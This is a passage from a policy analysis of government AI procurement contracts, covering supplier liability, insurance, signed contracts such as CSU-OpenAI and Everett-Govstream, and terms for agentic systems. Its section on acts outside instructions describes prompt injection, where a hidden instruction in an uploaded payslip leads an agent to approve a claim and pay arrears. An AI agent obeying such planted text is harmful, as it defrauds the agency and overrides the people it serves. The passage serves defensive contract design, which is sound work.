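Suppose the housing supplier can run a test before each update for $20,000, and the test would catch any fault like this one. If the supplier is liable for the full $1.35 million, it saves money by testing whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 1.5%. If it only has to refund $231,000, testing saves it money only when the chance is above about 8.7%. An update with a 5% chance of such a fault has an expected loss of $67,500, so the test is worth running, but a supplier that risked only the refund would expect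 to lose $11,550 and would save money by skipping the test.

This is a good argument for making the supplier liable for more than its fee, but a weaker one for making it liable for the whole loss. The supplier can prevent the faulty update most cheaply, but the agency can limit the damage afterwards. At $56 an hour, the weekly recheck of refusals costs about $1,200, or $61,000 a year. It would almost certainly have found the fault within two weeks, avoiding at least 300 extra wrongful refusals and $900,000 of the loss. An agency that could recover every dollar from the supplier would have less reason to pay for the recheck.

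Suppliers also object to liability on the grounds that they do not control developers, as they did with the notice duties. In its August comments, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA for a safe harbour from liability for suppliers that fail to comply because the developer refuses to cooperate or change its standard terms. Open-weight models make the problem harder, because a supplier can download one without signing a negotiated agreement with the developer. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, told GSA that the June draft's flow-down duties were unworkable for developers of these models.

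A safe harbour makes sense for information that only the developer has, but it would go too far if it also covered wrong decisions. The supplier chose the model, built the housing system around it and could have tested the update on old claims. The agency did none of this and has even less influence over the developer than the supplier has. If neither the supplier nor the developer is liable, the loss falls on the agency and the households, and the companies have less reason to look for a better model.

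#### The price of liability

A supplier that accepts more liability will charge more for the service. If there is a 10% chance each year of a $1.35 million loss like the one from the housing update, the expected cost is $135,000 a year, which would add nearly 7% to the yearly price. The supplier may charge even more than that because a single bad year could ruin it. A national government can usually absorb such a loss more easily than a small company can, so paying the company to carry the risk may be poor value.

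The agency pays for the expected loss either way, through a higher price or from its own budget when something goes wrong. It gains from transferring the risk only if this makes the supplier more careful. The supplier's liability must therefore be high enough to make testing worthwhile, but that may be much less than the Australian default of $24 million. Suppliers often set their prices according to their maximum liability as well as the likely loss, so the agency could pay extra for cover it will almost certainly never need.

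The liability cap should also depend on how the system is used. In its comments on the March draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) suggested sorting AI into incidental, supporting and core uses, with systems that make decisions counted as core. The coalition wanted these categories to narrow the scope of the clause, but they would also work well for setting caps. A tool that drafts internal memos could have a cap of one year's fees. A system that refuses housing support needs a cap based on the number of people it can harm before someone stops it.

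#### Small suppliers and insurance

A supplier with $4 million in yearly revenue and $300,000 in profit could promise to pay $24 million, but it couldn't keep the promise. A claim for $1.35 million might bankrupt it, leaving the agency with an unpaid claim and nobody to repair the software. Large companies can make the same promise more credibly, so high liability caps may push small firms out of the market and leave agencies with fewer choices.

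Insurance is the usual solution. A professional liability policy can cover a supplier whose negligence causes a client's loss, but it may exclude promises that go further than the supplier's ordinary legal duties, such as a warranty on error rates that makes the supplier pay even if it was careful. A cyber policy often requires a security failure, and the housing update didn't involve one. Some insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers offer specific cover for AI, and the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

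Insurers have reason to be cautious about shared models, because one faulty update can affect every client on the same day, while ordinary professional mistakes tend to affect one client at a time. If ten agencies each lose $1.35 million, their claims total $13.5 million. If the supplier's policy has a yearly limit of $5 million, it could pay each agency about $500,000. The housing agency might see a certificate for $5 million, assume it was fully covered and recover just over a third of its loss.

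The agency should ask to see the exclusions in the supplier's insurance policy as well as the limit, and find out whether the same limit also has to cover claims from the supplier's other customers. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the supplier needs to keep the cover for some time after the contract ends. If no insurer will cover the risk at a reasonable price, the agency may do better to accept a lower cap on the supplier's liability, spend more on its own checks and set money aside for corrections.

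### A draft payment term

Contracts often use service credits, which reduce the fee when a supplier misses a service level. Credits are simple to apply but tend to be small. A credit of 10% of the monthly fee would give the housing agency about $16,700. Some contracts also make credits the buyer's only financial remedy, in which case the agency could not claim the rest of its loss.

A fixed payment for each wrongful refusal would come closer to the actual loss, but wrongful refusals are hard to count. The sample of 400 claims in the accuracy term is large enough to show that the limit has probably been exceeded, but too small to calculate a large payment. If the true rate is 4%, an estimate from one such sample could easily be wrong by about 290 refusals over six weeks, or more than $860,000. The parties should use the sample to establish the breach and the full recheck of past refusals to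 calculate the payment.

The following term assumes the same caseload and yearly price as before.

> (1) The Supplier warrants that the System will meet the accuracy term throughout the contract. (2) If the System does not, the Supplier must pay the Buyer's reasonable costs of (a) finding and correcting the extra wrong decisions; (b) emergency help for the people affected; (c) compensation that the law requires, or that the Buyer pays under a published policy; and (d) extra staff while refusals are stopped. (3) These costs are direct losses. They do not include benefits the Buyer already owed. (4) If the Buyer has not done the weekly recheck, each party pays half the costs of extra wrong decisions made more than two weeks after the fault began. (5) The Supplier's liability under this term is limited to $3 million in each contract year. Removal costs, refunds and service credits do not count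 towards this limit. The limit does not apply to losses from a fault the Supplier knew about and did not report. (6) The Supplier must hold insurance of at least $3 million a year, reserved for this contract, that covers wrong outputs without a security failure. It must give the Buyer the full policy before the contract starts and at each renewal, and keep the cover for two years after the contract ends. (7) The Supplier must pay within 30 days of receiving evidence of the costs. If it disputes part of the amount, it must pay the rest.

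In the original housing case, the agency hadn't done the weekly recheck. The supplier would pay the whole $450,000 cost of the 150 extra wrongful refusals in the first two weeks. The parties would split the cost of the other 300 equally, at $450,000 each. An agency that did the recheck but missed the fault by chance would recover the full cost, up to the cap.

The cap is 150% of the yearly price, the same percentage as in the British framework terms. Each week of undetected errors costs about $225,000, so the $3 million cap covers about 13 weeks. That is more than twice as long as the fault lasted, and the alarms in the earlier terms should make such a long delay very rare.

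Suppliers will probably object most to paying compensation under a published policy, because the agency could write a generous policy and charge them for it. The parties could attach the policy to the contract and limit the payment for each household. Excluding these payments from the supplier's liability would be worse, since it would penalise an agency for compensating people before they sued. A small supplier may be unable to find insurance reserved for one contract. The agency could then lower both the cap and the insurance to an amount the supplier can obtain, and count the rest of the possible loss as its own when it compares bids.

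## Whether model terms reach signed contracts

A good payment term helps the housing agency only if the supplier signs it. Suppose a government publishes a template contract that limits wrongful refusals to 2%. An official still has to get that limit into the signed contract. Someone at the agency then has to measure wrongful refusals and, if they exceed the limit, make the supplier repair the system or pay.

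Buyers can lose the protection at each step, and the losses multiply. As a hypothetical example, if half of all purchases went through a negotiated contract, half of those contracts included the limit, and half of those buyers measured refusals, only one purchase in eight would have an enforceable limit. The evidence on signed contracts comes from interviews, audits and a few texts that public bodies or journalists have released, and there is even less on enforcement. Even Deloitte's refund to the Australian government was an agreement between the parties, so it didn't test a clause.

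### What buyers in seven US cities reported

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees who handle technology or purchasing in seven US cities, held from December 2023 to June 2024. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to build AI themselves.

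All seven cities had standard terms for buying IT, covering subjects such as data security and data ownership. Suppliers often brought their own. One procurement specialist described negotiating indemnities with AI suppliers, including whether the supplier would cover the city if somebody sued it for bias. Another city, struggling to reach its supplier, checked the contract and found that it was entitled to five support calls. The housing agency could easily use up five calls before its complaint reached an engineer.

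The cities also had to sign before they could use a system that the supplier kept behind a paywall, so they were negotiating over errors they hadn't seen. Once the harm appeared, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but cities often didn't renegotiate. The housing agency would face the same problem if it had to agree on an error limit before it knew that the system's normal rate was 1%. It could instead buy a short pilot on old claims, or sign a contract that sets the limit after three months and lets the agency leave if the parties can't agree.

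Three of the cities had already changed their purchasing practices for AI. Many employees borrowed wording from the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement, but most cities planned to take only the items that mattered most to them. Leaving out items is sensible when they don't fit the purchase, but it can also separate terms that depend on each other. For example, a city might keep the duty to fix AI incidents but drop the right to monitor the system.

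Suppliers often refused to amend their terms or to give basic information, such as accuracy figures for different demographic groups. The effect of a refusal depended partly on who could stop the purchase. One city required every AI purchase to pass a review, and its IT director rejected a system after the supplier called basic performance information "proprietary". Reviewers in some other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards.

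Johnson and colleagues found the cities through their own contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Smaller cities probably have fewer lawyers and technical staff, so their contracts may well be weaker. The researchers didn't interview suppliers, who might have called some of the same requests unreasonable. The interviews ended before the current EU, Australian and GSA texts existed. The interviews are good evidence of how terms get lost, but not of how often it happens now.

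### What suppliers disclose when buyers ask

An agency filling in a blank accuracy annex will probably start by asking the supplier for figures. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that the agency won't get many. The paper examines the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about how a system works, what data trained it and how well it performs. The team analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

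Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as word error rate. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The housing agency couldn't copy that into its contract because it wouldn't know which responses the supplier had tested or what counted as accurate.

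Suppliers said little for several reasons. Some feared that public records laws would reveal their methods to competitors. Others rented a model and couldn't find out what data it was trained on. The coalition also publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so many suppliers treated the form as an advertisement. One answered a question about performance by reporting a 70% to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report.

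These suppliers chose to fill in the form, which is a requirement for joining the coalition, so they may be more open than average. But a supplier might disclose more in a private negotiation than on a public form. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation but is a poor basis for a technical evaluation. They recommend adding independent audits, pilots or tests.

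The agency could attach the completed form to the contract and require the supplier to keep the answers true. That would make a stated accuracy of 90% binding, but it would also give the next supplier a reason to leave the number out. A test on the agency's own claims is a safer way to set the limit.

### Two signed contracts

California State University signed the *OpenAI Services Agreement* on 17 January 2025. Its data security clauses use the name "Contractor" for the supplier and appear to come from the university's standard terms. The clauses on the service itself mostly use "OpenAI" and read like the company's own terms.

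The university's contract requires OpenAI to report any unauthorised use or disclosure of university data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and to reimburse the university in full for investigating and remedying it. OpenAI must also give 60 days' notice before materially weakening its security measures.

The terms on outputs are much weaker. The university is "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate, and OpenAI doesn't promise that they will be. OpenAI may update the service periodically, but it has to notify the university if an update materially reduces functionality. The university may then end the contract on 30 days' notice and get back part of its fees. OpenAI might not have to notify the university if an updated model offers the same functions but makes more mistakes.

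The contract voids all click-through terms but, unusually, ranks OpenAI's Service-Specific Terms, which the company publishes on its website, above the negotiated agreement. The version that applies is normally the one in force when the university last signed an order form or renewed. An official who renews without rereading those terms could therefore accept new ones that override the negotiated agreement.

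These terms may be tolerable for a general chat tool, because a student or employee reads each answer before using it, but they would suit the housing system badly. The update would probably not be a breach unless OpenAI's documentation had promised a level of accuracy. Without a breach, the agency would have no basis for a claim, even though the cap of 12 months' fees would be $2 million, more than the $1.35 million loss. If the agency had built the claims software itself, it might have to indemnify OpenAI against claims from the households, as far as the law allowed, because the customer's indemnity covers claims related to its own applications.

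The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) is much closer to what the housing agency needs. Everett, Washington, approved the two-year, $460,000 contract with Govstream.ai on 2 July 2026. It requires the supplier to let people override any output of its AI features and to give the city the means to measure false positives and false negatives. The city can audit the supplier's work at no extra cost.

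The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, an exhibit to the same contract, prevail over any conflicting terms. They define an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near-harm event", which includes giving false information. If the city asks, the supplier must investigate a suspected incident and immediately stop using an AI feature. If the supplier doesn't promptly resolve the incident, the city gives it 30 days to do so. The supplier must then show that the feature is fixed or confirm that it is unsuitable.

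The exhibit covers the same subjects as the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement, including incidents, repairs, monitoring and audits, so the city probably started from that template. If so, negotiation can leave model terms largely intact.

| Subject | California State University and OpenAI | Everett and Govstream.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Unauthorised use or disclosure of data, within 72 hours; no duty to report wrong outputs | Harm or near-harm, including false information; investigation when the city asks |
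| Override | Absent | City staff can override any output |
| Stopping the system | No duty on the supplier to stop at the buyer's request | Supplier must stop an AI feature when the city asks |
| Model change | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | No advance notice in the risk and operating requirements |
| Accuracy | Customer must evaluate it | City can measure error rates; no maximum in these requirements |
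| Liability | Cap of 12 months' fees, with exceptions; indemnity for intellectual property claims | Indemnity for third-party claims over the AI features |

Everett's terms would have let the housing agency stop the system on the day it learned of the wrongful refusals, but the agency would still have had to find out about them. The supplier must monitor its AI features and promptly report behaviour that violates the operating requirements. However, those requirements set no maximum error rate, which leaves the same gap as a blank Annex G in the EU clauses.

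Like the EU indemnity, the one in the City of Everett's exhibit leaves out the buyer's own costs. Whether it is capped could also be disputed. In the main agreement, the city accepted a limit on liability for all but two of the kinds of claim covered by that agreement's separate indemnity. The city could argue that the exhibit's indemnity has no cap because the exhibit prevails, and the supplier could answer that the two documents don't conflict.

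The contracts differ in date, product and supplier, so comparing them can't show which difference produced the better terms. Everett and the Californian city of Santa Ana publish more of their contracts in online archives. One example is the City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026) with Madison AI. A researcher could collect a few hundred such contracts and count how many have an incident clause or an error limit.

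Figures on the use of templates are a poor substitute for a count of signed contracts that contain the model terms. Kuehnert and colleagues report that the GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public-sector members and that more than 300 public bodies use its FactSheet, but a city can join the coalition and send out the FactSheet without changing its contracts. The EU and Australian clauses are also optional, so the number of buyers who download or consult them would not show how many include them in signed contracts.

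### How agencies buy AI without the terms

Many AI purchases are too cheap to be negotiated. The cities in the interview study let staff buy below a certain price without a tender, often with a purchasing card. In these cases, the city accepts the supplier's terms unchanged. The thresholds were meant to direct attention to risky purchases, but they use price as the measure of risk.

Suppose ten housing caseworkers each pay $20 a month for a chatbot to summarise payslips. The subscriptions cost $2,400 a year, or less than two cents a claim. If the chatbot misreads the same payslips as the $2 million system, and the caseworkers rely on its summaries, it could harm just as many households. An agency can catch such purchases by requiring a review of any tool that will affect claims, whatever it costs. One city in the study reviewed every arrangement with a company, including donations. In another,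 the IT department often learned of cheap purchases only afterwards.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI outside formal tenders. Staff in several cities told them they did so, but nineteen interviews can't establish what share of AI governments acquire this way.

Very low prices also weaken the remedies when the liability cap depends on the price. In August 2025, GSA announced that federal agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. If a contract at that price had the same cap as California State University's, an agency could recover no more than $1 for most breaches, and under a free trial the cap would be zero. An agency that tries a free tool on real claims should set the cap as a fixed sum, or use only old claims until it has a proper contract.

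An agency can also acquire AI through software it bought years ago. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes purchases directed by agencies from those driven by suppliers. k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, a blog summary of the audit, gives the example of a chatbot that a supplier added to GSA's facility management software without being asked. The Department of Veterans Affairs ordered medical software that included AI. According to the summary, supplier-driven purchases are faster and sometimes useful, but without suitable contract language the agency has no performance benchmarks and no protection if the model gets worse.

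A new feature may come with its own terms. Granicus, which sells software to governments, provides its AI functions "as is" and makes the customer solely responsible for checking the answers. Its service levels don't apply to the foundation models (large general-purpose models) behind those functions. If the housing agency's supplier moved the calculations to a foundation model under similar terms, the agency could lose any service level its old software had for correct calculations, without signing a new contract.

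Six of the city employees described struggling to turn off AI functions in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but an agency can't so easily drop the system that pays its claimants. An agency can best secure the right to switch off new AI features when it buys or renews the software.

A federal agency can pay a reseller for ChatGPT while the terms of use come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Enterprise Agreement* for orders under the GSA Schedule, in a copy that the reseller Carahsoft stored in 2024, makes OpenAI's policies part of the contract. The contract can also include an OpenAI web page that the agency uses to place its order. If a reseller promised the housing agency an error limit, it couldn't count on keeping that promise unless OpenAI made a matching one.

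Cities also "piggyback", or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. They often can't add terms, so they depend on how well the first buyer negotiated. Piggybacking can spread good terms as easily as bad ones. A city that joined a contract like Everett's would get the right to stop the system without having to ask for it.

Buyers also remove some terms deliberately. Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, a law firm's guide to the Australian clauses for suppliers that use AI in their services, warns agencies against copying them unchanged. If a consultant needs approval for every use of AI, a large project could stall while officials handle the requests. Keeping detailed records of AI use may also cost the supplier money, which it may pass on to the agency. Mallesons recommends that all contracts for goods and services keep at least the supplier's duty to tell the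 agency about AI use, and that agencies choose the other clauses according to the size, value and subject of the purchase. Dropping the record-keeping clause probably matters little for a small consultancy report, but for a system that decides claims, the agency would lose the evidence it needs to correct wrong decisions.

### Whether joint purchasing changes the terms

A city that buys 50 licences has little bargaining power, but a national government or a group of states might get terms that no city could. Large orders reduce the price. WBUR (2026), a public radio station in Boston, published an offer from OpenAI that charged $13 a month per licence for 10,000 licences and $7 for 40,000. Going from 30,000 to 40,000 would have added only $120,000 a year, or $1 a month for each extra licence. The price also included customer support for the whole contract.

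The federal government's latest agreement with OpenAI runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 and includes training, usage estimates and tools to control spending. MeriTalk reports that it drops the standard fee of $15 per user a month for eligible governments and halves the cost of usage. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported a similar deal with a small supplier, which gives government customers discounts on licences and pilots until September 2028.

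Large buyers have also negotiated changes to some legal terms. California State University got OpenAI to accept that click-through terms were void, that OpenAI couldn't train models on the university's content, and that it would pay the full costs of a data incident.

But nearly all of them concern data and security, for which public bodies have had standard wording for years. Despite its size, the university got no promise about accuracy. The signed text doesn't show whether the university asked for one and OpenAI refused, or whether nobody asked. It is plausible that nobody asked, since one city employee told Johnson and colleagues that the risk of inaccurate answers was "not part of the conversation" when the city bought a chatbot.

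Bargaining also changes what the buyer asks for. GSA softened its clause after two rounds of comments, and Will reports that Palantir had called for GSA to withdraw the rule. People other than suppliers also had influence. The final definition of the "government usage context", which helps decide what counts as protected government data, uses nearly the same questions that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed in July. Public comments can improve or weaken a clause, but the version that reaches contracts is the one the buyer thinks enough suppliers will sign.

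Timing can matter as much as size in determining whether a contract includes model terms. OpenAI's new agreement began 18 days before contracting officers had to use GSA's clause in new contracts, so it may not include the clause. An agency ordering under that agreement should ask GSA whether it does.

Everett's $460,000 contract gives the city the right to override outputs and stop the system, which the California contract lacks. This suggests that ready-made wording may matter as much as buying power, although Everett's supplier may have needed the sale more than OpenAI did. Still, copying a template takes very little work, and a supplier that has accepted the terms once will find it harder to tell the next city that they are impossible.

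Joint purchasing would probably still help most with getting developers to announce model updates they would otherwise make silently. Everett and its supplier may both be unable to get that notice themselves.

### Whether anyone enforces the terms

A buyer can't enforce a term without knowing that the supplier has broken it. The city employees said suppliers often provided no performance results after a system went live. Four of the 19 described evaluating systems themselves, while seven thought monitoring and audits should be the supplier's job. In one city, the supplier of a gunshot detection system neither shared results nor explained how to assess the system, so staff had to develop their own measures.

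If the housing agency and its supplier each expected the other to do the weekly recheck, the 2% limit would have no effect, however well the contract was drafted. Before it signs, the agency should name the person who will do the recheck. The agency has more reason than the supplier to want an honest result, because a supplier that finds a high error rate may owe money.

According to FedScoop, federal auditors at GAO analysed 44 AI contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and found that the agencies they examined weren't systematically collecting lessons from them. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* points out that this limits agencies' ability to reuse terms that worked. For example, an agency might drop a clause as unnecessary when another agency had used it to make a supplier withdraw a faulty model. Officials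 at GSA and four departments told GAO that they had difficulty defining requirements and contract terms, testing early, evaluating systems continuously and getting access to experts.

That audit result concerns record-keeping, so it isn't a count of weak contracts. Inside State Government's *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit* reports that auditors examined 26 of the largest agencies in New South Wales and found weaknesses in more than half. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covered grants, consultants, purchasing cards and technology, including AI. The figure combines all of these areas, so it doesn't show how many agencies had weak AI contracts either. The weaknesses in card controls are still relevant, because staff can use cards to buy AI that nobody has reviewed.

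Auditors could test whether each contract is enforced by asking the agency for the last error measurement, the last notice from the supplier and the action that followed. An agency that could produce none of these would not be enforcing its contract. Sharing these records would also help other buyers, including records of cases in which a supplier refused to comply and the agency gave up.

Everett's contract may eventually provide evidence of whether a supplier switches off an AI feature when a customer asks. The contract was only five months old in December 2026, and the city may not yet have had a reason to stop anything. If it ever does, the outcome will be worth publishing for other cities.

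## Which gaps matter most when the system acts on its own

Everett's contract lets the city stop an AI feature after something has gone wrong. That may be too late if the feature can make payments or send messages by itself. Suppose the housing supplier offers to make its system agentic, so that after deciding a claim it would write to the claimant, tell the landlord, pay the rent and book a hotel room for a family with nowhere to sleep.

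### From advice to action

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels at which software could help schedule a meeting. At the first, it suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it sends the invitations and notifies the user afterwards. At the fourth, it continuously monitors people's calendars and reschedules the meeting within set limits.

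A housing system at the third or fourth level would bring the agency new risks. No caseworker would see a letter before it went out. Some mistakes would be permanent, such as a letter that causes a family to lose its home. The system would hold credentials, such as passwords for the payment and email systems, so an intruder, or the system by mistake, could do anything those accounts allow. The system might also commit the agency to something when dealing with another company's agent, such as a hotel chain's booking software. If it misread a request and booked 40 rooms for 30 nights at $120 per room per night, with no right to cancel, the hotel would expect the agency to pay $144,000.

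The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes between an agent's "action-space", meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow, and its "autonomy", meaning how far it chooses its own way to reach a goal. A contract can define the action-space much more precisely than the autonomy. The parties can list the agent's tools and state whether the agent may use each one only to read data or also to change it. Such a list is little help with a "computer use agent", which clicks and types as a person would, because a web browser gives it access to almost anything.

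### What governments are trying out

The UK has been working on an agent for job seekers. In August 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology invited bids for a "virtual companion" inside the government's app, starting with people entering or returning to work (DSIT, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion*, 2025). In January 2026, the trade association techUK (2026) reported a partnership with Anthropic to design and pilot an assistant that gives job seekers advice and practical help. Use is optional, and the pilot was due to begin later in 2026.

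A job seeker who gets bad advice from such an assistant can still ignore it. The risk would rise if a later version submitted benefit forms for them, because a wrong answer could stop a payment before they knew about the error.

Singapore's government has tested computer use agents with Google, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) suggests more cautious uses, such as an agent that gathers data for a compliance review or one that collects the information staff need to approve an application. The Canadian guide similarly favours narrow internal tasks, with public servants authorising any action of consequence. The housing agent would take such actions without that authorisation.

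### Contract terms and guidance

The final GSA clause is the only core text that names agents, so a supplier of an agent owes the same duties on data, notices and flow-down as a supplier of a chatbot. But neither *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* nor Will describes any limit on what an agent may do. The EU clauses and the Australian cloud template could also cover a housing agent, but their drafters mainly had outputs in mind.

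Most of the detail is in guidance, which doesn't bind suppliers. DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published on 4 June 2026, lists things that agencies "must" or "should" do, and DTA expects agencies that use AI agents to apply it. If a supplier built an agent that logged in with a caseworker's password, the agency would fall short of the addendum even though the supplier might have complied fully with its contract.

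IMDA's framework, written for any organisation that deploys agents, recommends using contracts to allocate responsibility to outside companies for security, performance and data protection, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. A contract that covered only those three could still leave out spending limits and the duty to undo a wrong action.

British guidance is more introductory. *AI Insights* (2025), a series for the public sector, added documents on agents in April 2025. One, *AI Insights Integrated Agents*, warns that staff can now create highly autonomous assistants inside many suppliers' products, and that these "demand careful consideration in their design". The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* says an update to the government's advice on buying AI was planned for April 2026.

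| Text | Whom it addresses | What it adds on agents |
|---|---|---|
| GSA final clause | Suppliers, once it is in a contract | Names agentic systems in its scope |
| Australian addendum | Federal agencies | Separate credentials, automatic rollback, an accountable person |
| Canadian guide | Federal departments | Limits on tools, protected logs, reversible actions |
| Singapore framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |
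| UK *AI Insights* | Public sector staff | Explanations and design advice |

An agency can make any of this guidance binding by copying the relevant parts into its requirements. It should first replace terms like "consider" and "where possible", which could allow a supplier to take no action.

### Five terms that an agent needs

#### Limits on authority and spending

Contracts usually describe what a system is for, as in Annex A of the EU clauses. A stated purpose is a poor limit on an agent, because an agent meant to pay housing support could pay a landlord ten times the rent and still be within that purpose. GSA's March draft gave the government the right to connect the AI system to government systems for any lawful purpose, but didn't limit what the AI system could do once connected.

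Suppose the housing agent misreads a monthly rent of $900 as $9,000 in 20 payments a week. The agency overpays $162,000 a week, or $972,000 in six weeks. If the payment software rejects any payment above $2,000, the agency overpays nothing, even if nobody notices the fault.

An agent's accounts also determine its authority. DTA's *Agentic AI addendum* requires agencies to give each agent its own identity, limit its access to the information and tools it needs, and prevent it from giving itself more access. Otherwise, a supplier in a hurry might connect the agent through a senior manager's account, which would give the agent the manager's power to approve payments of $50,000.

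#### A log of actions

A log of outputs records that the system refused a claim, while a log of actions also records that it emailed the landlord at 2:05 pm, which account it used and whether anybody approved the message.

GSA's March draft would have partly required this. Its definition of "Data Outputs", which the government owned, included any "action produced by the AI System", and the supplier had to provide tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processed government data. The final clause, however, excludes "technical system-level generated information" from data outputs. A supplier could therefore argue that a record of the agent using the payment tool is technical information and belongs to the supplier. The agency could reply that the record reveals how the agency works and so falls within the clause's new definition of "government usage context". It would be easier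 to name the log in the order and state that the agency owns it.

The agent should not be able to edit the log, as the Canadian guide recommends. The agency should also copy the log before the contract ends, because the March draft required suppliers to delete all government data at that point unless the government directed otherwise. In Australia, DTA says only that agencies "should" have audit logs across agents and tools, so a busy agency might leave them out.

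#### A duty to reverse

A duty to reverse would go further than the override in the EU clauses. The supplier would have to help undo the effects of a wrong output, for example by restarting a payment and sending the landlord a correction.

Software engineers often plan for this with a rollback, which restores a system to an earlier state. DTA lists automatic rollbacks among its mandatory design measures. But rolling back the claims database doesn't unsend an email, and it might erase valid claims that arrived since the last good copy. The parties need to agree on a way to undo each type of action. If there isn't one, the agency should ask whether the agent ought to take that action. The Canadian guide calls for a legal review to identify uses that would be inappropriate without a full "undo".

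#### Responsibility for acts outside instructions

Suppose a claimant uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim and pay a year's arrears, and the agent follows it. Engineers call this prompt injection. The Canadian guide includes a case study in which it causes an agent to leak sensitive information. The agency didn't give the instruction, and the supplier may say that it didn't either.

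Government guidance establishes who is accountable for the agent within the agency. DTA's *Agentic AI addendum* requires agencies to hold people accountable for an agent's decisions, and suggests this should apply even when the agent acts alone over several steps. The Canadian guide places accountability on a named owner when the agent acts "within approved permissions", and recommends pausing the agent if that person leaves without a successor. Neither document settles whether the supplier must reimburse the agency for an act outside those permissions.

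The supplier should normally pay in the payslip case, because it built the part of the system that failed to distinguish a document from an instruction. The agency should pay if its own staff gave the agent permission to approve arrears and the agent used that permission as instructed.

#### Notice of a new tool

Giving a model a new tool can make its existing errors more harmful. If the housing model misreads payslips but can only draft letters, a caseworker may catch the error. If the supplier then connects the model to the email system, the same error reaches the landlord.

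The contract term on changes proposed earlier lists the agent's tools, but an agent's powers can grow without a change to that list. For example, the supplier might let the agent edit the claims database instead of only reading it, which requires no new tool or model version. Memorandum M-25-22 calls for federal agencies to get notice of new *AI* features, which don't include ordinary payment software. The duty to notify should therefore cover permissions and accounts as well as tools.

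Notice from the supplier won't help if the agency's own staff grant the permission. DTA suggests monitoring for changes in an AI agent's constraints and authorisations, which would catch changes made by either the supplier or the agency.

### Ranking the gaps

The harm from a fault depends on how many wrong actions the system takes each week (*n*), how many weeks pass until somebody notices and stops it (*t*), and the average harm from each action (*h*):

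harm = *n* × *t* × *h*

The housing update causes 75 extra wrongful refusals a week. If a clerk reviews refusals before they go out and catches two thirds of these, 25 still reach households each week. Over six weeks, 150 households receive an extra wrongful refusal with the clerk's review, and 450 without it. At $3,000 per refusal, the total cost is $450,000 with review and $1.35 million without it.

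The real difference may be larger, because the clerk would go from overturning about 17 refusals a week to 67. If the clerk reports this increase and the agency stops refusals after one week, the update affects only 25 extra households. Without the clerk, it affects 450, or 18 times as many. An agency that removes the clerk needs another way to notice faults, such as the weekly sample.

Some wrongful refusals do permanent harm. Suppose a refusal that the agency later corrects counts as one point of harm, and one that makes a family lose its home counts as ten. If a tenth of wrongful refusals end in a permanent loss, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 points. Six weeks without a clerk then cause 75 × 6 × 1.9 = 855 points of harm, compared with 450 if the agency could undo every refusal.

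To compare the five terms, assume that each has the following effect on its own:

- **Limit on authority:** a clerk must approve each refusal, so *n* falls from 75 to 25. To keep the comparison simple, the clerk doesn't raise the alarm.
- **Notice of a new tool:** the update also let the system write to landlords, which raised the share of permanent losses from 2% to 10%. With notice, the agency blocks the tool.
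- **Action log:** the agency reads the log every four weeks, so it notices the fault after four weeks instead of six.
- **Duty to reverse:** a wrongly refused household normally waits about three weeks until somebody notices the fault and three more while caseworkers recheck files. Immediate reversal removes the second wait, so a refusal that the agency can undo counts as half a point.
- **Responsibility for acts outside instructions:** this changes who pays, but none of the three factors.

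| Term in the contract | Factor it changes | Harm if 10% is permanent | Harm if everything is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | None | 855 | 450 |
| Limit on authority | Wrong actions per week | 285 | 150 |
| Notice of a new tool | Harm per action | 531 | 450 |
| Action log | Weeks until detection | 570 | 300 |
| Duty to reverse | Harm per action | 653 | 225 |
| Responsibility | None directly | 855 | 450 |

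The limit on authority ranks first in both columns. When everything is reversible, the duty to reverse rises from fourth to second. Notice of a new tool loses its value in that case, because the only losses the tool adds in this example are permanent.

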